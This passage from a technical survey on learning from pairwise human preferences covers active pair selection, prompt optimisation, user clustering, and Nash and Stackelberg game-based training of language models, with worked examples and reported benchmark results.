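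Wei and colleagues add exploration bonuses to a version of DPO that limits average cost. The cost might represent harmfulness, and the learner estimates it from separate pairwise comparisons. Their online guarantees do not depend on how well the original data cover the good replies.

### Choosing which pairs to label

Active label selection chooses which comparisons are worth paying to label, whereas the methods described so far change how the model trains. Active Preference Optimization (Das et al., 2024) lets the learner choose the prompt as well as the replies, and selects the comparisons where the estimated utility gap is most uncertain.

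MaxInP's calculations show why this works for linear utilities. If each duel is the widest available in a fixed pool, then after T duels no pair in the pool is wider than about √(d/T). Multiplying this width by the allowance for error, which is of order κ√d, gives a shortfall of at most order κ·d/√T on every prompt in the pool, ignoring logarithms. Random selection doesn't guarantee this, because it may miss a rare type of prompt. The learner also doesn't need MaxInP's set of plausible maximisers, since only the final policy counts.

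In 2026, Melikidze and colleagues tested several rules for choosing which replies to compare in their ActiveUltraFeedback pipeline. For each of about 60,000 prompts, 30 open-weight language models wrote a reply. A reward model estimated the quality of each reply and the uncertainty of that estimate, and a selection rule then picked two replies. A large language model scored both from 1 to 5 on truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness and following instructions, and the reply with the higher average won.

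Melikidze and colleagues then used each dataset to train the same 8-billion-parameter model, Tulu 3, by DPO, and to train a separate reward model. The table gives the gain over the untrained model, on a scale from 0 to 1. The middle column averages four benchmarks covering mathematics, instruction following, truthfulness and chat. The last column shows results on RewardBench 2, a test of reward models.

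| Selection rule | Replies judged per prompt | Gain of the DPO model | Gain of the reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random pair | 2 | 0.046 | 0.278 |
| Most uncertain pair | 2 | 0.016 | 0.297 |
| Double Thompson Sampling | 2 | 0.023 | 0.224 |
| MaxMinLCB | 2 | 0.016 | 0.230 |
| Best and worst of all 30 | 30 | 0.111 | 0.318 |
| Fixed large and small Qwen models | 0 | 0.137 | 0.100 |
| DRTS | 2 | 0.127 | 0.312 |
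| DeltaUCB | 2 | 0.120 | 0.339 |

For DPO, choosing replies at random beat all three rules from the dueling-bandit literature. For reward models, it beat two of them and scored within 0.02 of the third, the most-uncertain rule, a difference that Melikidze and colleagues treat as noise on that test. Double Thompson Sampling and MaxMinLCB found two excellent replies, as intended, but the trained model had little to learn from the small difference between them.

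Melikidze and colleagues' own two rules pick contrasting replies. *DRTS* makes two random draws of the utilities, then shows the best reply under one and the worst under the other. *DeltaUCB* shows the pair for which the upper bound on one reply's chance of beating the other is highest. This is the naive rule from the first section, which never reduces its regret because it keeps comparing the best option with the worst. It is one of the best rules here because regret doesn't count. Training on 5,000 to 10,000 labelled pairs chosen by DRTS or DeltaUCB gave better DPO models than training on 60,000 random pairs. Reward models improved more gradually and needed about 40,000 pairs to match those trained on a full dataset chosen without active selection.

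The advantage over random choice depends on the training method. With IPO and SimPO, two alternatives to DPO, random pairs and Double Thompson Sampling also did well, but only with large datasets. The fixed Qwen pair needs no judge because it assumes that the larger model's reply is better. It did much worse with IPO and SimPO than with DPO.

Chen and colleagues' results seem to support the opposite conclusion. When they trained with DPO on duels between the current model and the weak starting model, the win rate after three rounds was 89.4%, compared with 91.2% when both replies came from the current model. A likely explanation is that the better reply in their duels usually came from the model in training, which learned little by beating a weak opponent. In ActiveUltraFeedback, the better reply could come from a much stronger model, and DPO taught the smaller model to produce similar replies.

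ActiveUltraFeedback saves labels but not computation, since 30 models still have to answer every prompt. Its judge was a language model whose preferences followed directly from its scores. Human judges may be less consistent, particularly about close pairs, and the experiments do not show how that would change the ranking of the rules.

### Choosing instructions and pooling similar users

A developer who can't retrain a model can look for a better instruction to give it. *Prompt Optimization with Human Feedback* (Lin et al., 2024) treats the candidate instructions as the options. The user chooses between the replies that two instructions produce. A neural network predicts each instruction's utility from a numerical representation of its text, and the learner then picks a pair by much the same rule as NDB-UCB. This problem is closer to the original theory than training a model is, because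 the learner can check every instruction on a finite list.

One user rarely answers enough questions to train such a predictor. In *Online Clustering of Dueling Bandits*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2025) therefore pool the answers of users with similar tastes. They assume that users fall into a few groups, that everyone in a group has the same utility function, and that these functions differ between groups by at least a fixed amount. The learner isn't given the groups in advance.

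The linear algorithm, *COLDB*, starts with a graph that links every user to every other. When a user arrives, *COLDB* takes all users still connected to that user, directly or through others, and fits one set of weights to their combined duels. It shows the option with the highest estimated value and a challenger chosen by upper confidence bound, then updates its estimate of that user's own weights. If this estimate differs enough from another user's, the algorithm removes the link between them. A second version, *CONDB*, uses a neural network instead of linear weights.

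With 50,000 duels spread across 1,000 users in ten equal groups, each user answers about 50, but each group answers about 5,000. Once the learner has identified the groups correctly, pooling each group's answers would make typical errors about a tenth as large. Wang and colleagues prove that regret falls as the average group grows. Early in a run, however, the learner treats all users alike, so a person with unusual tastes first gets recommendations suited to the average user. The assumption that group members have identical utilities also fails when their tastes are only similar.

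### What survives when networks replace confidence sets

Exact confidence bounds are available only in special cases. MaxInP's ellipsoid applies if the network's features stay fixed and the true utility is a weighted sum of them. CONDB's theory covers networks so wide that they behave like linear models, as in neural dueling bandits. ActiveUltraFeedback instead trains several small networks on top of a frozen language model and uses the spread of their predictions as its measure of uncertainty. The resulting intervals are not guaranteed to contain the true utility, and networks trained on the same data can all be wrong in the same way.

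XPO doesn't need intervals, so more of its proof applies to language models. The equation for the shortfall holds for any policy, including a neural network. Xie and colleagues also say that the guarantee still holds when the learner collects labels in larger batches and updates less often. But the proof requires a policy that minimises the combined loss, and the exploration term makes this loss non-convex even for simple policies. Xie and colleagues expect the minimisation to become harder as τ shrinks, which is when exploration matters most. A developer can't check how close training has come to the minimum, because that would require knowing the lowest loss any policy can reach.

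## Nash and Stackelberg learning from human feedback: games between policies

XPO, GEB and most other methods for training language models on duels assume that every reply has a utility. If preferences form cycles, no utility fits them and there may be no best reply. Nash and Stackelberg learning from human feedback drop this assumption and evaluate a policy by how well it does against other policies.

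### When no utility fits the answers

A population can have cyclic preferences even if each member ranks the options consistently, but there is a limit to how strong the cycle can be. Any ranking of A, B and C agrees with at most two of the statements "A is better than B", "B is better than C" and "C is better than A", so across a population the three win probabilities add up to at most 2. In the uneven cycle from the section on Sparring, A beats B with probability 0.6, B beats C with 0.7 and C beats A with 0.8. These add up to 2.1, so no mix of consistent users could produce that cycle. Bradley–Terry noise in their answers would not raise the limit, because it has the same effect on each duel as drawing a new ranking.

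Some judges must therefore value a reply differently depending on which alternative it is compared with. For example, a judge might prefer the shorter of two replies when they seem equally accurate, but the more accurate one when the difference is obvious. If each reply in a series is shorter and slightly less accurate than the one before, this judge can prefer every reply to its predecessor and still prefer the first to the last.

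In *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback*, Pásztor and colleagues compared 20 replies to each of many prompts and found preference cycles for 57% of the prompts. The preferences came from the votes of five learned scorers, one each for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. These scorers matched human ratings on only 59% to 78% of held-out pairs, so 57% is a rough guide to how often human preferences form cycles.

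Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, work out when a utility can fit a dataset. For a given prompt, let N(y, y') be how often y appears as the winner and y' as the loser. A Bradley–Terry utility fits exactly if and only if there is a positive function h such that, for every pair in the data,

N(y, y') / N(y', y) = h(y) / h(y').

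Around any cycle, these ratios must multiply to 1. In the uneven cycle they are 1.5, 2.33 and 4, and their product is 14.

A developer can guarantee that the Bradley–Terry model fits by drawing winners and losers independently, for instance winners from a strong model and losers from a weak one. The utility of a reply is then the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the strong model to its probability under the weak one. This utility reflects what people want only to the extent that the strong model does. If someone instead writes each winner by editing the loser, the two replies are closely linked, and Pukdee and colleagues warn that the Bradley–Terry model may not fit.

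When no utility fits exactly, training converges to the one that minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence between true and predicted win probabilities, averaged over the pairs in the data. The result therefore depends on which pairs the data contain. If all three pairs of the uneven cycle appear equally often, B and C get the same utility, 0.41 above A's, and every predicted win probability is off by 0.2. If the data never compare A with C, the utility fits the other two pairs perfectly and ranks A first, but it predicts that A beats C 78% of the time, when the true figure is 20%. Leaving out a different pair instead would put B or C first.

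More data does not remove this error. In a simulation by Pukdee and colleagues with 131,072 duels, the average error in the win probabilities was 0.028 when a utility existed and 0.066 when none did. The choice of pairs also matters on real data. Pukdee and colleagues trained reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of several datasets and tested them on UltraFeedback, a set of general instructions. The model trained on SHP ranked 78.4% of test pairs correctly, compared with 74.0% for the model trained on the more safety-focused HH-RLHF. The HH-RLHF model predicted larger utility gaps, but the SHP pairs covered the differences between the test replies better.

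Ranking policies by average utility can put them in the wrong order, even when the utilities are perfect. Suppose replies X, Y and Z have utilities 0, 2.20 and 0.69, and policies are constrained to give X twice the probability of Y. The policy with the highest average utility, 0.73, gives X two thirds of the time and Y one third. A policy that always gives Z averages only 0.69, yet its reply is preferred to that policy's 50.5% of the time. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023) give this example in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* and conclude that a learner should optimise preferences directly.

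### The preference model as payoff

Munos and colleagues replace the reward model with a *preference model*, which takes a prompt and two replies and estimates the chance that a randomly chosen person prefers the first. They apply the game behind the von Neumann winner to policies, with the estimated chance of winning as the payoff. The goal is a *Nash equilibrium*, a pair of policies where neither player gains by switching alone. Without a penalty, the equilibrium policy is a von Neumann winner.

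Each player also pays a penalty for moving away from the starting model π₀:

P_τ(π beats π') = P(π beats π') − τ·KL(π, π₀) + τ·KL(π', π₀).

The preference model is most reliable for replies like those in its training data, which often come from the starting model. The penalty keeps both players near such replies and ensures that there is exactly one equilibrium. However, with the penalty, other policies can beat the equilibrium policy more than half the time. In the uneven cycle, the equilibrium without a penalty gives A, B and C probabilities of 33%, 50% and 17%. With a uniform starting model and τ = 0.1, these become about 24%, 48% and 28%, and B beats this mixture 53% of the time.

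### A self-play update

Munos and colleagues' algorithm, *Nash-MD*, improves the policy by having it play against a version of itself that is slightly closer to the starting model. With step size η, each update has two parts:

1. The opponent m blends the current policy π with the starting model: m(y) ∝ π(y)^(1−ητ) · π₀(y)^(ητ).
2. The new policy raises the probability of replies that beat the opponent: π_new(y) ∝ m(y) · exp(η · P(y beats m)).

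Consider the uneven cycle again, with a uniform start, τ = 0.1 and η = 1. Against the uniform opponent, A wins 43% of the time and B and C each win 53%, so the new probabilities are 31%, 34% and 34%. After another update they are 29%, 36% and 35%. B has moved ahead of C because C gets most of its wins against A, so A's shrinking share affects C more.

If the step size shrinks at the right rate, the policy after T updates satisfies

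KL(equilibrium, current policy) ≤ 8 / (τ²(T + 1)).

For τ = 0.1, this bound falls to 0.01 after about 80,000 updates. The bound does not depend on the number of possible replies, which is an advantage for language models, but it assumes the learner can compute P(y beats m) exactly for every reply.

For neural networks, Munos and colleagues draw one reply from the current policy and one from the blended opponent. The reward is the estimated chance that the first reply beats the second, minus one half. The weight of the starting model in the blend can now be chosen freely. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) describes this choice as a trade-off between self-play (weight 0) and training against a fixed opponent (weight 1).

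Munos and colleagues tested this on text summarisation, with the large language model PaLM 2 as the judge. The policy trained with a weight of 0.125 beat a conventional RLHF policy in 59.8% of comparisons. The policy trained by pure self-play beat the RLHF policy in 48.9%, and the one trained against the fixed starting model did so in 14.8%. Munos and colleagues do not treat this as evidence that their method is better than RLHF, because the two methods relied on different learned models and they had not tuned each method's settings.

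### Does the final policy converge?

In many self-play methods, only the average of all past policies approaches the equilibrium, while the current policy may keep circling it. This is a serious drawback for language models, because using the average would mean storing every past network and picking one at random for each reply. Recent work therefore focuses on *last-iterate convergence*, where the final policy itself approaches the equilibrium.

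In *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)*, Zhou, Fazel and Du (2025) have the learner make a trial update against its current policy, then go back and make the real update against the trial policy. With exact win probabilities, each update multiplies the distance to the equilibrium by at most 1 − ητ, which is much faster than Nash-MD's 1/T rate. Noise in the estimates leaves this rate unchanged but adds a fixed error, which is larger when the noise has higher variance.

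The proof requires the step size η to be at most 1/(τ + 2K + 1), where K is the number of possible replies. With three replies, τ = 0.1 and the largest allowed η, the convergence bound halves about every 49 updates. A language model has so many possible replies that the allowed step size is tiny and the guarantee has no practical meaning.

Zhou and colleagues still found good results when they fine-tuned a 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model. The best EGPO checkpoint beat the starting model 77.4% of the time. Nash-MD reached 72.9%, and *magnetic preference optimization* (MPO), another game-based method, reached 71.9%. A different implementation of Nash-MD reached only 55.2%, so the implementation of the update can matter more than the choice of algorithm.

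MPO did slightly worse than Nash-MD against the starting model but beat Nash-MD in direct comparisons, which Zhou and colleagues take as a sign of non-transitive preferences. But MPO beat both Nash-MD and the starting model, so the results don't form a cycle. The example with X, Y and Z shows that win rates between policies can fail to follow a single ranking even when every reply has an exact utility.

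Both convergence proofs assume that the learner can adjust the probability of each reply separately, but in a neural network all the probabilities depend on shared weights. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* analyses this case under regularity conditions that limit, among other things, how flat the objective can be away from its optimum. Plain self-play then converges if τ is large enough. For small τ the proof fails, and in experiments on small games the policy sometimes got worse during training.

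To fix this, the paper adds a second penalty, for moving away from the previous stage's policy. This makes the game at each stage more stable, and the policies from successive stages approach the equilibrium of the original game for any τ up to 1. In the general case with prompts, the learner needs about 1/ε⁴ comparisons to come within ε of the equilibrium, or about 1/ε² under stronger assumptions.

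The practical version, *Nash Prox*, replaces the previous policy with a moving average of the network's weights. On a Gemma 3 model with 4 billion parameters, Nash Prox beat online DPO 53.4% of the time and online IPO, which amounts to plain self-play, 56.3% of the time. Online DPO, which assumes a utility, also beat online IPO 52.8% of the time. Dropping the utility assumption did not help by itself in this test, and the extra stability seems to have mattered more.

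All these methods can query the preference model for any pair of replies. A player who sees only the results of its own choices has much less information. For a broad class of two-player games with this limited feedback, *Efficient Uncoupled Learning Dynamics with Õ(T^(−1/4)) Last-Iterate Convergence in Bilinear Saddle-Point Problems* (2026) gives a convergence rate at which halving the error takes about 16 times as many rounds.

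### Stackelberg learning: answer first, then improve

Pásztor and colleagues let the players move one after the other. The Leader answers the prompt, and the Follower sees that answer and tries to write one that people would prefer. The Leader aims for an answer that is hard to improve on. Both players are policies that write replies, whereas the players in MaxMinLCB are parts of one selection rule.

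In the uneven cycle, without penalties, the game has the following outcomes:

| Leader's answer | Follower's best reply | Leader's chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| A | C | 0.2 |
| B | A | 0.4 |
| C | B | 0.3 |

The Leader chooses B and secures 0.4. If both players moved at the same time, the first player could secure 0.5 by playing the von Neumann winner. Randomising doesn't help the Leader in the sequential game, because the Follower sees which answer it drew. The von Neumann winner would win with probability only 1/3 · 0.2 + 1/2 · 0.4 + 1/6 · 0.3 = 0.317. The sequential game therefore has a solution in which neither player randomises.

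The Follower's answer improves on the Leader's, but it need not be better in general. Here the Follower replies to B with A, which loses to C 80% of the time and is the easiest of the three options to beat. Pásztor and colleagues see the benefit in offering alternatives to a single user. In the earlier example of three equal groups with the rankings A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, two independent draws from the Nash mixture include a user's favourite with probability 56%, and three draws with probability 70%. A Leader's answer followed by one improvement includes it with probability 67%, and adding a second improvement guarantees it, because the Follower moves around the cycle.

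With penalties, the solution is unique, and each player faces an ordinary RLHF problem. The Follower's utility for a reply is the probability that the reply beats the Leader's answer. The Leader's utility for an answer is the average probability that the answer beats the best Follower's reply. Pásztor and colleagues train one network for both roles. In the Follower role, the input is the prompt, the Leader's answer and an instruction to improve that answer. They give the Follower's part of the loss a larger weight so that the Follower adapts quickly to changes in the Leader. So far, the convergence guarantee covers only the average of the policies and assumes that each probability can be adjusted separately.

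### How Stackelberg learning performed

Pásztor and colleagues first trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with half a billion parameters, on prompts from HelpSteer2. This dataset contains 11,826 dialogues with human ratings. The votes of the five learned scorers served as the preference model. The baselines were RLOO, a reinforcement-learning method that uses a reward model, and the neural version of Nash-MD. The table gives win rates in percent, according to the same preference model:

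| Policy | Against the untrained model | Against RLOO | Against Nash-MD |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO | 59.3 | – | 39.3 |
| Nash-MD | 72.1 | 60.7 | – |
| Stackelberg Leader | 73.4 | 61.3 | 50.3 |
| Stackelberg Follower | 80.0 | 65.6 | 59.4 |

The Leader did about as well as Nash-MD, so the advantage comes from the second answer. The trained Follower beat its own Leader in 60.5% of comparisons, and it improved on Nash-MD's answers in 60.0%, although it had never trained on them. The same instruction to improve an answer did not help Nash-MD, whose new answers beat its old ones only 49.3% of the time.

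In a larger test, Pásztor and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Tulu 3 model with a 70-billion-parameter judge. On AlpacaEval 2, corrected for reply length, the win rate rose from 8.8% to 35.0% for the Leader and 44.6% for the Follower. A DPO model trained from the same starting point scored 33.4%. Without the correction, the DPO model was ahead, with 40.2% to the Follower's 34.5%. On IFEval, a test of following exact instructions, the Follower scored 61.9%, down from the starting model's 67.5%. The researchers suggest that the longer prompt may be the cause, since the starting model's score also fell when it acted as Follower.

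### Exploring where the preference model is uncertain

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) points out that Munos and colleagues take the preference model as known. In *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model*, Ye, Xiong and colleagues (2024) learn it during training and combine the game with confidence bounds. They doubt that a fixed dataset can contain enough relevant comparisons, because different models write very different replies. For instance, they measured an average KL divergence of 456 between the 7-billion- and 2-billion-parameter versions of Gemma.

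Their algorithm assumes a finite class of preference models that contains the true one. Each round has three steps.

1. The learner finds P̂, the model in the class that best fits the answers so far. The *main agent* is the equilibrium policy of the penalised game under P̂.
2. A second policy, the *enhancer*, is the opponent for which P̂ is least certain about the main agent's chance of winning.
3. The main agent and the enhancer answer a large batch of prompts, and the judge compares their replies.

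To measure uncertainty about an opponent, the learner looks for the model P in the class that maximises

|P(main beats opponent) − P̂(main beats opponent)| / √(λ + D(P)),

where D(P) is the total squared disagreement between P and P̂ on past duels, averaged over the batch size, and λ is a small constant. The ratio is large if P agrees with P̂ on the old duels but not on the new one. With linear utilities, it is at most a constant times MaxInP's width, applied to the average features of the two policies' replies.

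As with XPO, the main agent can do badly only if the estimate is wrong about some duel, so the enhancer looks for the opponent against which that error could be largest. The *eluder coefficient* d, which is related to the eluder dimension, limits how often the uncertainty can be large. After about 2d rounds, with high probability, at least one of the main agents is within ε of the equilibrium value against every opponent. The learner needs a separate validation set to identify it.

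The total number of comparisons is of order d²/ε² times the logarithm of the class size. For d = 10, ε = 0.1, a million candidate models and a 5% error level, the theorem requires 20 rounds of about 740,000 comparisons each.

Using uncertainty only to choose the opponent means the main agent never has to solve a game over a whole confidence set. CoLSTIM divides the work similarly. Ye and colleagues could not compute the uncertainty for a neural network, so in their experiments the enhancer drew four replies from the main agent and kept the winner of a small tournament among them.

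After three rounds with a 7-billion-parameter Zephyr model, the trained policy beat one trained by IPO on a fixed dataset 78% of the time. It scored 17.7% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 9.4% for the IPO policy. These results support collecting new comparisons during training. They do not test exploration by uncertainty, because the enhancer did not use uncertainty and neither of the two trained baselines collected new data.

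### The cost of two policies, mixed answers and learned judges

Both players in a game between policies can share one network, so training need not take twice the computation. Nash learning allows this because the game is symmetric, and Stackelberg learning because the Follower is the same model with a longer prompt. Pásztor and colleagues estimate that their training takes about as much computation as other methods that draw two replies per prompt. The opponent can be the larger computational burden. Nash-MD's blend requires the probabilities of two networks for every word, and *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* left Nash-MD and EGPO out of its language-model tests because each configuration would have taken around 1,000 hours of GPU time. Stackelberg learning avoids the blend, but the user has to wait for the model to generate two full answers.

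Pásztor and colleagues also object that a Nash policy may answer the same question differently each time, which is a problem where users need consistency. Munos and colleagues regard this randomness as an advantage when people disagree. Their example has three replies and three types of people in nearly equal numbers, whose majority preferences form a cycle. If the first type makes up 31.3% of the population and the others 34.3% each, RLHF without a penalty always gives the first reply. If the first type becomes slightly more common than the others, RLHF switches entirely to the second reply, while the Nash probabilities shift by only a few percentage points. The difference matters less with a penalty, because the best policy then randomises under Nash learning, Stackelberg learning and ordinary RLHF alike.

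The most serious objection is that the equilibrium depends on a learned preference model, which can mispredict people's preferences. Munos and colleagues reply that a preference model is at least less sensitive than a reward model to the choice of training pairs. With unlimited data, it would learn the correct win probability for each pair it sees, whereas a reward model fitted to cyclic preferences changes with the mix of pairs. But with limited data, the preference model is also unreliable for unfamiliar replies.

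Ye and colleagues trained a preference model and a reward model on the same data, starting both from an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. The preference model was right on 94.8% of reasoning pairs in the RewardBench test and the reward model on 87.8%, while their scores on chat were nearly equal. A correct solution beats an incorrect one regardless of the other options, so the gain on reasoning probably comes from reading the two solutions side by side and is weak evidence about cycles. Ranking with the preference model also takes more computation, since it has to evaluate pairs of replies instead of single ones.
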